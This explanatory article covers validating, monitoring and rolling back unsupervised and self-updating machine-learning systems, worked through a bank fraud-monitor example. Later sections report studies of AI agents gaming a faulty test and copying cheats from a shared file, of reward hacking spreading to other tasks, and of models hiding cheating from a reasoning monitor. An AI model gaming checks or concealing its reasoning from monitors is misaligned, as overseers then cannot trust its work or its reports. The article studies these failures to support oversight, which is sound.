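# Monitoring machine-learning systems that learn without labels or update themselves, and switching them off

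## What unsupervised and self-updating systems are

In machine learning, programs derive their rules from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. An unsupervised system learns from data without recorded right answers. It typically groups similar cases or picks out unusual ones. A self-updating system keeps learning after release, so its behaviour changes while people rely on it. A system can be both. Banks use such systems to look for fraud, and network operators use them to look for intruders.

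Organisations usually test a system before release and trust the result afterwards. That result is less reliable for unsupervised systems, because testers have few correct answers to check the output against, and for self-updating systems, because they keep changing after they pass the test. Organisations therefore have to rely more on monitoring these systems in use and being able to switch them off.

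### Models, labels and ground truth

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in a case, such as a payment or an X-ray, and returns an output, such as a score. To train the model, a program repeatedly runs examples through it, measures how far the outputs fall short of some goal, and adjusts the weights slightly to shrink the gap.

The model is often a small part of what an organisation runs. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, uses "ML system" to mean the model, the data pipelines that feed it, the software that serves it, the applications that use its outputs and the people who act on those outputs. A system can therefore change while the model inside it stays the same.

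Ground truth is the right answer for a case, independent of the system's output. In fraud detection, the ground truth for a payment is whether the account holder authorised it. A label is a record of the ground truth for one case. Every payment has a ground truth, but a bank has labels only for the few that somebody investigated or a customer disputed.

### Two separate questions

People describe both unsupervised and self-updating systems as "learning by themselves", but the phrase covers two separate properties. An unsupervised system learns from data that isn't labelled with right answers. A self-updating system changes while in use, whereas a locked system stays fixed until its developer releases a new version. A system can be unsupervised, self-updating, both or neither, and there are real products of all four kinds.

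| | Locked | Self-updating |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with labels | IDx-DR (eye disease) | FICO Falcon's adaptive scoring (card fraud) |
| Trained without labels | NASA's Inductive Monitoring System (spacecraft faults) | Darktrace (network intrusion) |

IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. Its developer trained it on images that specialists had marked, and the US Food and Drug Administration authorised it in 2018 as a fixed product. Banks use Falcon to score card payments for fraud. Its adaptive component adjusts the scores as analysts confirm or dismiss cases, using each decision as a new label.

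NASA's Inductive Monitoring System, which flight controllers have used for equipment on the International Space Station, groups archived sensor readings into clusters and measures how far each new reading is from the nearest cluster. Engineers choose data from periods when the equipment was working normally, but nobody labels individual readings. Darktrace's software learns what normal traffic looks like on a customer's network without examples of attacks, and keeps updating what it has learned as the traffic changes. It can also cut off a suspicious connection without waiting for a person.

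### How a system changes

The most familiar kind of change is planned retraining. The developer gathers new data, then trains, tests and releases a new version, which stays the same until the next release. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) summarizes this cycle in four steps: train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. The old version's test results and approvals do not carry over to the new one, and *In-Cell Learning* (2026) ranks this loss above the price of computing.

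A fully self-updating system changes its weights after each new case or batch of cases, instead of keeping them frozen while in use. An examination on Monday therefore doesn't cover the version in use on Friday.

A system can also change through stored memory while its weights stay fixed. The software writes notes about past cases into a file or database and gives the model the relevant ones when a new case arrives. An operator can delete a harmful note, but, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out, nobody has a reliable way to remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights.

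Some products fall between planned retraining and batch updating. The clearest commercial example is Composer, a programming model from the software company Cursor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle that collects billions of word fragments from users' sessions, converts users' reactions into a reward signal, adjusts all the weights, runs a set of tests and releases the result if nothing has become significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours. Composer meets the definition of a locked system because each version is fixed and tested, but it also meets the definition of a self-updating one because its behaviour changes as it learns from the cases it handles. Treating it as self-updating seems safer, since an outside examiner could hardly finish a thorough test of one version before the next arrived.

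### Text prediction, memory and silent replacement

A language model, the kind of model behind a chatbot, spends most of its training predicting the next word of existing text. In one sense this training has billions of labels, because the text itself contains each next word. Researchers call this self-supervised learning, and The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don't learn on their own* gives text prediction as a standard example. But these labels only show whether the model predicted the text correctly. If a hospital uses the model to summarise patient records, ground truth is whether the summary is accurate, and the prediction stage has no labels for that, so it is unsupervised for the hospital's purpose. Developers then usually train the model further on human ratings of its answers. These ratings are labels of a kind, but they record what people preferred, which is not always what was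 true.

A chatbot with memory is a self-updating system built around a locked model. Its weights are the same for every user, but it answers a returning customer differently because it has notes from earlier conversations. How much this matters depends on who shares the memory. If the notes affect only one user's conversations, the product stays close to what its developer tested, but a shared store that feeds every later case can change the behaviour of the whole system. A chatbot that only looks things up in a fixed library, which its conversations never alter, remains locked.

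The third hard case is a product that a customer buys as fixed and that the supplier then replaces without notice. It isn't self-updating, because it learns nothing from the customer's cases. But to the customer it is hardly locked either, because they couldn't see the release that replaced the old version. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) uses "version drift" for cases where the model stays the same but the supplier changes how it runs, for example through new safety filters or default settings. It uses "product drift" for cases where the name comes to refer to a different model. An example of product drift occurred in 2026, when Google began answering requests for gemini-3.7-flash with gemini-3.8-flash. The definitions still work in this case if "locked" describes what the developer does and the customer checks for changes even when a product is called locked.

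### Whether commercial language models keep fixed weights

As of late 2026, the main AI companies offer model versions whose weights stay fixed. Anthropic makes the firmest commitment. Its *Model IDs and versioning* says that the company never updates the weights behind an existing model identifier and gives each improved version a new one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page says developers can use "snapshots" to lock in one version. Praising or correcting a chatbot during a conversation does not change its weights, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains. Composer is an exception. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) also describes a November 2026 experiment in which researchers at six American universities had a model edit some of its own 27 billion weights, though each session started again from the original. No company was serving the edited model to customers.

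Fixed weights guarantee less than they seem to, for two reasons. The first is that the same name can later refer to a different version of a model. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an update to GPT-5.5 Instant on 28 May 2026 that changed its response style in both ChatGPT and the service for developers, under the same name. Google Cloud offers aliases for its Gemini models that automatically switch to the newest stable version. *LLM Code Smells* (2026), a catalogue of faults in software built on language models, treats reliance on such a name as a defect, because the program's behaviour can change without any change to its code.

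The second reason is that the software around a model affects its answers. Anthropic acknowledges that changes to request routing, safety classifiers or the method of choosing words occasionally produce small differences in behaviour. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI reduced the default time its models spent reasoning and accidentally also reduced it for customers who had chosen GPT-5.2's longer "Extended" setting. It restored that setting on 4 February.

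Outsiders can detect some changes in how a supplier's model responds. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 model addresses at ten suppliers, and tracked the probabilities each model gave for the first fragment of its reply. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, which customers might expect to be the most stable because anyone can download the weights. They found none at OpenAI's 19 addresses. The method cannot tell a new model from new hardware or software, and none of the four suppliers the researchers approached gave details of a change.

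Facchini did find a difference at OpenAI. Facchini asked a dated version of GPT-4.1 to decide how much to invest in a start-up whose founder varied only in name and university. In September 2025 the model gave founders from elite universities 16,950 euros more on average; a year later, under the same identifier, the gap was 12,966 euros. This is compatible with the results of the hourly checks, which ran only to December 2025. Neither study had access to the weights, so customers still have to rely largely on the supplier to tell them whether the weights have changed.

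### The example system: drift, thresholds and errors

The example system is a payment monitor at an invented bank. It scores 1,000,000 payments a day by how unusual they are and flags the top 5,000, of which staff review 200. Every night it refits itself to recent payments without fraud labels. It is both unsupervised and self-updating, like Darktrace in the table.

A threshold is the score above which the system flags a case. Here the bank fixed the number of flags per day, so the threshold changes from day to day. On a day with ten times the usual fraud, the monitor still produces exactly 5,000 flags, so a manager who watches only the number of flags won't notice the increase.

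A false alarm is an incorrect flag, here one on an honest payment. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and recall is the share of the cases being sought, here frauds, that the system flags. Suppose that 1,000 of the day's payments are fraudulent and that the system's 5,000 flags include 400 of them. Precision is 400 out of 5,000, or 8%, and recall is 400 out of 1,000, or 40%. The other 4,600 flags are false alarms. If staff pick their 200 flags at random, they can expect to find about 16 frauds.

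Raising one of the two measures usually lowers the other. If the bank doubled the flags to 10,000 and caught 500 frauds, recall would rise to 50% and precision would fall to 5%. Simple accuracy would not help the bank choose between them, because a monitor that flagged nothing would classify 99.9% of payments correctly.

Conditions outside the system also change. Data drift is a change in the cases a system receives, as when holiday shopping begins or the bank buys a rival with older customers. Concept drift is a change in which answer is right for a given kind of case. Small transfers to new recipients might be mostly honest one year and mostly fraudulent the next, after criminals adopt them. Either kind of drift can happen without the other. Data drift is visible in the payments themselves, but concept drift may leave the mix of payments looking the same.

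Self-updating adds a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs shape the data it later learns from. If the bank blocks flagged payments and leaves them out of the nightly refit, today's flags help determine what tomorrow's model treats as normal. Composer's developers encountered a similar loop when they discarded training examples in which the model issued an invalid command. Because those examples carried no penalty, the model came to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

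### How the safeguards depend on one another

Validation means showing, before or during use, that a system is fit for its intended purpose. It also provides the expected values, acceptable limits and reference version (a frozen, tested copy of the system) that monitoring uses for comparison. Monitoring is the continuing collection and analysis of data from the running system, and it should send a person an alert when a monitored quantity crosses a limit. Unlike a flag, which concerns one payment, an alert concerns the monitor itself. The person who gets the alert needs a way to respond, such as a rollback, which replaces the current version with an earlier one. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after release because automated monitoring had detected a rise in content flags. A more drastic option is a kill switch, a means of halting a running system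 quickly in an emergency without relying on the system itself. A kill switch needs a fallback to do the work, such as a simple rule or human staff, and a safe state in which the stopped system and whatever depends on it do no further harm. If the bank never established what normal performance looks like, its limits are guesses and its alerts mean little. If it has good alerts but kept no earlier version and has no other way to screen a million payments, the person on duty may see the problem clearly and still hesitate to press the switch.

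## Validating a system when there are no right answers to test against

Testers usually validate a system by running it on cases with known answers and counting its mistakes. Developers of an unsupervised system have few such cases, so they use substitutes, such as a score for how neatly the system separates the data into groups. These substitutes don't measure whether the outputs are right, so a good score does not show that the system is fit for its purpose.

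This argument is largely sound, but more validation can be done without ground truth than it implies. The bank in the running example needs fraud labels only to show that its monitor finds fraud. It can confirm without them that the monitor scores a million payments on time and flags exactly 5,000 of them.

The truth is also missing less often than the argument suggests. *Fast Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Methods on Software Logs* (2026) says anomaly labels are typically unavailable in industry, but adds that engineers can often name days when a computer system ran normally. A bank has more information than that, from staff reviews and customer disputes. Usually the problem is that labels are few and come from unrepresentative cases, so developers use proxies. Naveed and colleagues list validating these proxies among six areas that need further work.

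### Scores computed from the data alone

The cheapest substitute is an internal score, which uses only the data and the system's output. For systems that group cases, a common choice is the silhouette, which Rousseeuw introduced in 1987. For a case i, let a(i) be its average distance to the other cases in its own group, and b(i) its average distance to the cases in the nearest other group. Then

s(i) = (b(i) − a(i)) / max(a(i), b(i))

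A case's silhouette lies between −1 and 1. A value near 1 means the case sits well inside its group, and a negative value means it is closer to another group. The silhouette of a whole grouping is the average over all cases.

The silhouette measures how compact and well separated the groups are. Suppose the bank groups payments by amount and gets one group of small purchases, around 20 euros, and another of rents, around 1,000 euros. A thief tries out a stolen card with a 25-euro purchase. If that payment is on average 5 euros from the other small purchases and 975 euros from the rents, its silhouette is (975 − 5) / 975, or 0.99. The fraudulent payment scores close to the maximum of 1 because the thief chose an ordinary amount.

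Detectors that work by reconstruction have a similar weakness. They learn to compress and recreate normal images or sounds, and they flag a case as anomalous if they recreate it badly. Developers who have only healthy examples cannot measure detection directly, as *A Domain Knowledge Informed Approach for Anomaly Detection* (2025) explains for sounds inside electric cars, so they often compare models by reconstruction error. *AUCp* (2026), which deals with medical images, argues that this selects for the best reconstruction, not the best detection. A model that recreates images very well may also recreate a tumour, leaving no error to reveal it.

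Ma, Zhao and colleagues, in *The Need for Unsupervised Outlier Model Selection* (2023), measured how well internal scores work for choosing an anomaly detector. They ran 297 candidate models, built from eight detection algorithms with various settings, on 39 datasets with known anomalies. They used seven families of internal scores to pick one model per dataset, and used the labels only to grade the picks. Their main grade was average precision, which summarises precision across all levels of recall and equals 1 for a perfect ranking.

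Picking a model at random gave an average grade of 0.342. Picking with measures that judge each model by itself gave between 0.322 and 0.354, which is not significantly different from random. The silhouette did slightly worse than random, even though the researchers had supplied the true number of anomalies. A clear gap between a detector's high and low scores doesn't show that the detector works, because a model that assigned every case a 0 or a 1 by coin toss would also have a very clear gap.

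Scores that favour models which agree with the other candidates did better, at 0.371 to 0.404, so agreement carries some information. But isolation forest, a fast detector that separates cases with random splits of the data, averaged 0.399 with randomly chosen settings, so there is little reason to train 297 models just to match it. Much better results were possible, since isolation forest was only about as good as the 84th best candidate on each dataset.

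Researchers have since tried other ways to choose a model. *Automatic Unsupervised Outlier Model Selection* presents a method that chooses a detector from results on earlier tasks. This in effect relies on the ground truth from those tasks, and it works only if the new task resembles them. *AUCp* reports more reliable choices than reconstruction error gives, in tests on seven image datasets. Both improve the ranking of models, but a bank that has found the best of 297 candidates still doesn't know whether that model catches 30% of frauds or 90%.

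### Kleinberg's impossibility theorem

For systems that group cases, a famous theorem might seem to rule out objective validation altogether. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, considered any procedure that takes the distances between cases and returns a division into groups, and proposed three conditions that a sensible one should meet:

- **Scale invariance:** multiplying every distance by the same positive number leaves the groups unchanged, so it doesn't matter whether the bank measures in euros or cents.
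- **Richness:** for every possible division of the cases, some set of distances makes the procedure return it.
- **Consistency:** if cases in the same group move closer together and cases in different groups move further apart, the groups stay the same.

Kleinberg proved that no procedure meets all three. A procedure that did would, by richness, put every payment in its own group for some set of distances, D, and all payments in one group for another set, E. If every distance in E is multiplied by the same large enough number, each becomes larger than the corresponding distance in D. By scale invariance, the procedure still returns one group. But starting from D and moving the payments apart can produce the same enlarged distances. By consistency, the procedure must then keep every payment in its own group, which contradicts the earlier result.

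Any two of the conditions are compatible. An analyst who fixes the number of groups in advance gives up richness, which many analysts find acceptable.

Ackerman and Ben-David, in *Measures of Clustering Quality* (2008), replied that the contradiction comes mostly from asking for a procedure that returns a single best answer. They instead considered a measure that scores any proposed grouping, and restated the conditions for it. Rescaling the distances must not change the score, tightening and separating the groups must not worsen it, and every non-trivial grouping must be the best for some set of distances. These conditions are compatible, and one measure that meets them divides each case's distance to the nearest group's centre by its distance to the second nearest, then averages the results.

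Their example starts with data in six clear groups. Each group then shrinks, and the groups move apart by unequal amounts until they form three distant pairs. Six groups still describe the data at least as well as before, but three now describe it better. Under Kleinberg's consistency condition, the procedure must still return six groups, while the restated condition requires only that the score for six not fall.

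The reply seems right to me on the narrow point that people can score groupings coherently.

No such score tests whether the groups are fit for their purpose, because the conditions concern only distances, and distances contain no information about what the groups are for. The bank could satisfy every condition with a grouping that separates rent from groceries but scatters fraud across both.

### Stable results and irrelevant features

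Another substitute is stability under resampling. The bank refits its monitor on several random subsets of the month's payments and checks whether it flags the same cases each time. If the flags differ widely, they depend on which payments happened to be in the subset, and the bank has good reason to distrust them. Agreement is weaker evidence, because an error in the data can produce the same false flags in every fit. If one shop's terminal has the wrong time and stamps every purchase 4 a.m., the monitor may flag that shop's customers each time.

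Researchers call reliance on an irrelevant feature a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for it in image models. They began with PubMedCLIP, which had learned from medical images and captions without labels for the task. They built a classifier on top of it to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Its accuracy, averaged over patients with and without the disease, was 88.6%. The X-rays came from two collections. The classifier was right about every image from one, but in the other, more varied collection it reported COVID-19 in 40% of the images from patients without the disease. When the researchers traced which parts of two X-rays made PubMedCLIP treat them as similar, they found it was matching text printed on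 the images.

Their other main case was factory inspection. A simple detector compared photographs of products with photographs of flawless ones, and missed 4% of the defects. When the researchers replaced the program that shrinks the photographs with a better one, which smooths the image as it shrinks it, the pictures improved but the detector missed 26% of the defects. It had relied partly on fine-grained noise left by the old program. Without that noise, the anomaly scores fell and many defective products scored below the threshold.

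Cross-validation, in which a developer repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest, does not expose such a flaw, because every part contains the same noise. Labels didn't expose it either, since the detector passed when the researchers checked it against ground truth for their test images, and failed only when the conditions changed. A developer needs to compare a system's output with the truth to claim that it is correct, but the claim then holds only for conditions like those of the test.

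Tracing the features a model relies on is a useful check that needs no labels, but it requires a person who knows, for example, that printed text is irrelevant to a lung disease. It can also suggest a repair. After Kauffmann and colleagues added a step that blurs the input, the inspection detector performed almost equally well whichever program shrank the images.

### Planted anomalies, expert review and later outcomes

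Testers can also make their own ground truth by planting anomalies. The bank might insert 500 imitation frauds modelled on last year's cases. If the monitor flags 450, its recall is 90% for frauds of that kind, but its recall for new kinds of fraud is still unknown.

The kind of anomaly planted in a test can determine which detector looks best. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms* compares four algorithms on data derived from 19 datasets, with both original and artificial anomalies. Isolation forest and a nearest-neighbour method were best at finding global anomalies, which are far from all other data. Local outlier factor was best at finding cases that are unusual only compared with their neighbours, or that break the usual relation between two features. A bank that planted only enormous payments would learn little about its chances of catching a 900-euro purchase on an account where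 purchases are normally 20 euros.

Expert review measures whether the system's output matches expert opinion. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) distinguishes cases where experts agree because they know the answer from cases where it is unclear whether their agreement means they are right. If the bank's reviewers all learned that purchases at large retailers are safe, they will all clear a purchase made at one with a stolen card.

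Sometimes expert opinion is the best available substitute for a right answer. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) deals with neurological patients whose treatment decisions make it impossible to know whether they would have recovered. It proposes scoring a model in the usual way where the outcome is certain, and against experts' guesses where it isn't. Reporting the two results separately at least shows readers how much of the evidence depends on those guesses.

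Later outcomes, such as a customer's complaint about a payment, are usually the closest substitute for the truth, but they arrive late and some never arrive. A customer who doesn't read statements won't dispute a small fraud, so the bank will record it as a legitimate payment. And if the bank blocks a payment, it may never find out whether the customer would have disputed it.

### Selective labels

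Blocked payments are an example of selective labels, where an earlier decision determines which cases get a label. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of bail. A court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases them, so the known outcomes do not come from a random sample of defendants.

In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) found a case in which selective labels reversed a model's ranking of patients. They trained three models to predict from an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, whether a patient would receive a stent or bypass within ten days. Only patients whom doctors had sent for catheterisation, an invasive examination, had labels. The researchers graded the models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random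 patient with the outcome above a random patient without it; guessing gives 0.5. The models scored 0.740 to 0.770 among catheterised patients. Among untested patients, they scored 0.381 to 0.478, worse than guessing, when graded on serious heart events in the next 30 days.

The cause is how doctors choose whom to test. Some heart disease doesn't show up on an ECG. A doctor who sees a normal ECG will usually order the invasive test only if something else is alarming, such as the patient's symptoms or a blood test. Tested patients with normal-looking ECGs are therefore often ill. A model that receives only ECGs learns to treat a normal one as a warning sign, which is wrong for untested patients.

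The two groups were measured on different outcomes, and heart events may be a poor stand-in for missed disease. Schubert and colleagues acknowledge that some missed disease causes no event within 30 days and that some events have other causes. But the stand-in alone can't explain the reversal, because a model they trained to detect blocked arteries, which show up more clearly on an ECG, scored 0.709 on the same outcome in the same untested patients.

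Statisticians often correct for selection by giving extra weight to labelled cases that resemble the unlabelled ones. In a simulation by Schubert and colleagues, this prevented the reversal when the weights were based on everything that had influenced the testing decision, but not when they were based on the model's input alone. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) develops an evaluation method for data where the chance that a label is missing depends on recorded features, but a hospital can rarely be sure that its records contain everything the doctor noticed.

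The bank's position is worse in one respect, because payments that score below the monitor's threshold have no chance of review. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) analyses systems in which a label appears only if the model's own score passes a threshold, and the payment monitor works this way, apart from customers' disputes. The bank has no labelled cases from below the threshold to give extra weight to, so it has to collect some.

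### What a random sample can show

The bank can estimate precision from the flags its staff already review, provided they choose the 200 at random from the day's 5,000. If they review the highest scores first, the result applies only to those. The earlier figures of 8% precision and 40% recall depended on knowing about every fraud. If nobody knows that, but 60 of the 200 reviewed flags turn out to be fraud, estimated precision is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 24% to 37%. The monitor would then be catching about 1,500 frauds a day among its 5,000 flags, with a plausible range of 1,200 to 1,850.

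Recall also depends on the number of frauds among the 995,000 payments that the monitor did not flag. Suppose staff check 1,000 of these at random and find no fraud. If a share p of the unflagged payments were fraudulent, the chance of finding none would be (1 − p)^1000, which falls to 5% only when p reaches about 0.3%. The sample is therefore compatible with a fraud rate of up to about 0.3%, or about 3,000 missed frauds. Recall could be anywhere from 1,500 / (1,500 + 3,000), or about 33%, to nearly 100%.

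The sample was still worth taking, because without it the bank could not have ruled out a fraud rate of 1% among unflagged payments, which would mean 9,950 missed frauds and a recall of 13%. A small random sample can rule out failures that large, but it is much less useful for confirming that recall is high. To show that recall is at least 90%, the bank would have to show that it misses no more than about 167 frauds a day. Its staff would have to check roughly 18,000 unflagged payments without finding a single fraud. At 200 reviews a day this would take 90 days, during which the monitor would refit itself 90 times.

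The bank could learn more from each review by choosing which payments to check. *Hidden Tails* (2026) treats missing outcomes as leaving a range of possible risks, and ranks further checks by how much they narrow that range relative to their cost. Staff might sample 1,000 of the 45,000 payments just below the threshold. If they found no fraud, the bank could conclude that this band contains at most about 135 frauds. It would learn nothing new about the remaining 950,000 payments, which would include any fraud that the monitor scores as entirely ordinary, so some reviews should still go to payments chosen at random from the whole unflagged pool.

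## Why test results expire when a system updates itself

After 90 days of checking unflagged payments, the bank would have an estimate for a monitor it no longer used. A milder version of this problem affects every system that keeps learning after its test, because an update may change the properties the testers found. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative writes that an evaluation of such a system has a half-life.

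After an update, an old test result is no longer guaranteed to hold, but it is not necessarily wrong. Many updates improve the system. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated a developer who retrains a simple diagnostic model on a growing set of patients. Accepting every update raised sensitivity, the medical term for recall, from 57% to 96% over 40 rounds, while refusing every update left it at 57%.

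Defenders of self-updating systems can also reply that developers could retest each update or limit how far the system moves from the tested version. How well either method works depends on how the system loses the properties that developers tested.

### A changed system, a changed world and a changed use

A test result can also go out of date while the system stays the same, because the outside world changes or the system is put to a new use. For example, a bank might test its monitor for flagging payments and then start letting it block them.

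A bank that has kept a reference version can usually tell whether the system is at fault. Suppose the reference version caught 90% of the imitation frauds planted in the original test. If the current version catches only 70% of the same frauds, the updates have damaged it. If both versions still catch 90% of the old frauds but only half of this year's, the frauds have changed.

### Forgetting

Training on new cases can destroy what a model learned from old ones. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and it can happen even when the model has enough capacity to learn both.

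Suppose a model has two weights, w₁ and w₂, and its output is w₁a + w₂b. Both weights start at 1. In the old cases, a and b are both 1 and the right output is 2, so the model is correct. In the new cases, a is 1, b is 0 and the right output is 3. If the developer trains on the new cases alone, w₁ rises to 3 but w₂ stays at 1, because w₂ has no effect on the output when b is 0. The model is now right about the new cases, but its output for the old ones is 4. Weights of 3 and −1 would have been right for both, but training on the new cases alone could not change w₂.

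The usual remedy is to mix old cases into each round of training, which in this example leads to the weights 3 and −1. This protects only the abilities for which the developer has kept examples. If the bank's monitor refits itself to the last 30 days of payments, by spring those payments will no longer include the December shopping season. The following December, the monitor will flag some ordinary gift purchases as unusual, leaving fewer of its 5,000 daily flags for fraud.

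A language model's learned tendency to refuse harmful requests is stored in the same weights as everything else it has learned, so updates can change it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives a plausible thought experiment about a coding assistant that learns from users' satisfaction. Users who object to a refusal often have a legitimate purpose, so the assistant gradually learns to refuse less, even though nobody has attacked it.

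Training a model on one task can change how it behaves on others. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites several studies from 2024 and 2025 in which models that learned to cheat on certain tasks also began to cheat on unrelated ones. A developer who retests only the task that an update was meant to improve would miss this.

### Feedback loops

A feedback loop can begin with correct predictions. Suppose a hospital uses a model to predict which patients will deteriorate, and treats only those with a predicted risk above 20%. Among 1,000 patients with a certain pattern of symptoms, 400 would deteriorate without treatment. The model correctly predicts a 40% risk, so staff treat them all, and only 100 deteriorate. If the model then refits itself to these records, it will predict a 10% risk for the same pattern. The next 1,000 patients with that pattern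 will go untreated, and 400 will deteriorate.

The harmful update would have passed a retest on recent records. In those records, 100 patients deteriorated. The old version had predicted 400, and the new version would have predicted 100. The new version correctly predicts how many patients deteriorate when staff treat them, but the hospital needs to know how many would deteriorate without treatment.

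The hospital has an accurate outcome for every patient, unlike in the case of the blocked payments discussed earlier, where the outcome was missing. Feng and colleagues raise the problem for a blood test that the company GRAIL was designing to detect cancer early. They warn that the right answer might not be measurable, because the test result will probably affect what patients and doctors do.

The hospital can record each treatment and train the model to predict a patient's risk without treatment, but if staff treat almost everyone with the pattern, the model has few untreated patients to learn from. Withholding treatment at random would provide more, but would usually be unethical. Records from before the hospital introduced the model avoid the loop, but they become less relevant as medicine changes.

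The bank also has a feedback loop. In the earlier example, its monitor missed 600 frauds a day, and the nightly refit includes them as ordinary payments. After 30 days they number 18,000. If many of them are similar, that kind of fraud looks more and more normal. This can happen by accident, or an attacker can cause it deliberately.

### Small losses that add up

An update gate is a set of conditions that a new version must meet before it replaces the current one. Gates usually allow a small loss in performance, because no test can show that two versions are exactly equal and because many updates improve one measure but worsen another. If a gate allows each new version to be one percentage point less sensitive than the version it replaces, ten updates can each pass and together lower sensitivity from 90% to 80%. The system would then miss 200 of every 1,000 sick patients instead of 100.

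Drug researchers use the term bio-creep for the gradual decline in effectiveness that occurs when each new drug only has to be about as good as the last one approved. Feng and colleagues simulated the same process for diagnostic software. A new version was acceptable if it lost no more than five points of either sensitivity or specificity (the share of healthy people the software correctly clears) and improved at least one of them. The simulated developer proposed versions that lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, swapping the two measures each time. Each update was acceptable, but every two updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points.

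The researchers averaged the results of 50 runs, each lasting 200 rounds. When the gate compared each proposal only with the last approved version, it approved almost nine updates per run, and sensitivity fell from the original version's 78.8% to 71.5%. When the gate required each proposal to be acceptable against every version approved so far, it approved about one update per run, and sensitivity ended at 77.8%.

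Comparing proposals only with the original worked about as well in that simulation, with a final sensitivity of 77.9%. It did worse in a second simulation, where the proposals improved for 15 rounds and then alternately declined and recovered. From the original's 69.7%, sensitivity rose to 79.9% by the end when proposals were compared with every approved version, but only to 74.9% when they were compared with the original alone, because later versions could then lose much of what earlier ones had gained and still be approved.

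### Testing until something passes

Frequent testing creates another risk. If a gate uses the usual 5% significance level, an update that is no better than the current version has a 5% chance of passing as an improvement. The chance that at least one of twenty such updates passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

or 64%. A bank that tested a useless update every night would approve about 18 a year. These figures assume fresh test cases each time. If the developer keeps reusing one test set and adjusting the system to do well on it, the risk is higher.

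The bank could make each test stricter, testing each of twenty updates at 0.25% to keep the overall chance of a bad approval at 5%. Over hundreds of updates, the tests would have to be so strict that real improvements would rarely pass. Feng and colleagues instead gave the gate an error budget. Each test uses part of the budget, and that part becomes available again once the test is more than 15 rounds old. This kept the expected number of bad approvals in any 15-round period to at most 0.2.

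Caution lowered sensitivity when the proposals were good. In a simulation where each proposal was four points better than the current version, average sensitivity over the whole run was 79.0% when every proposal was approved and 75.3% when the gate with the error budget was used.

More seriously, the gate relied on conditions staying the same. In another simulation, different versions were better at different times, so a bad update could look good during its test. The gate's final sensitivity was 63.3%, while keeping the original version gave 77.3%. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) studies gates for populations that change. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts might do a full review every couple of years and let an automatic gate approve updates in between.

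### When the system changes around a fixed model

In Vaid's experiments, a shared file turned teams of AI agents into self-updating systems although their weights never changed, so an update gate that checks only new weights would have missed the changes in behavior. Vaid gave the agents programming problems in which one faulty test rejected correct code. The instructions forbade writing code merely to pass that test. When agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated in this way. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that listed each teammate's last submission and whether it had passed. Among agents that saw a cheat that had passed, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

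A change in use affected how often agents cheated even before any cheat appeared in the file. When the file was empty, 30 of 68 agents cheated if their instructions included a sentence saying that code that passes the visible tests is accepted, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence.

Rejecting the cheats did not reliably prevent more cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat in the file, where it was nearly always marked as rejected. A developer who blocks bad work should therefore also remove it from any record that later agents read. Warnings from honest agents worked better when no cheat had yet been accepted. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning reduced this to 12, and a second reduced it to 2.

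The effect carried over to a new problem in the same conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents whose first file had been empty. When a new agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the rate was 39%, so starting a new conversation removed most of the effect.

Vaid's experiments show that a test of one agent working alone may not predict how the same agent behaves in a team. The percentages do not measure how often deployed agents cheat, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

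### Retesting and limits on change

Retesting every update keeps results current when tests are quick and ground truth is plentiful, but often neither is true. Suppose a hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 89%, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. It needs about 11,600 patients with the disease for each version, though fewer if both versions assess the same patients. Most hospitals would wait years for that many, so they can either accept a cruder test or update less often.

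Tests can also lose their value if the system learns from them. Vaid describes earlier work in which researchers used a monitor to detect cheating by reading a model's reasoning. When they made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward, models under strong training pressure kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid it. A developer therefore needs some tests whose results never feed into training.

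The second reply is to limit how far the system can change. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes that deployed models stay within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested, and be evaluated again if they move beyond it. Choosing that distance is hard. A tiny change in the weights can move many cases across a decision threshold, so it is safer to measure changes in the outputs than in the weights.

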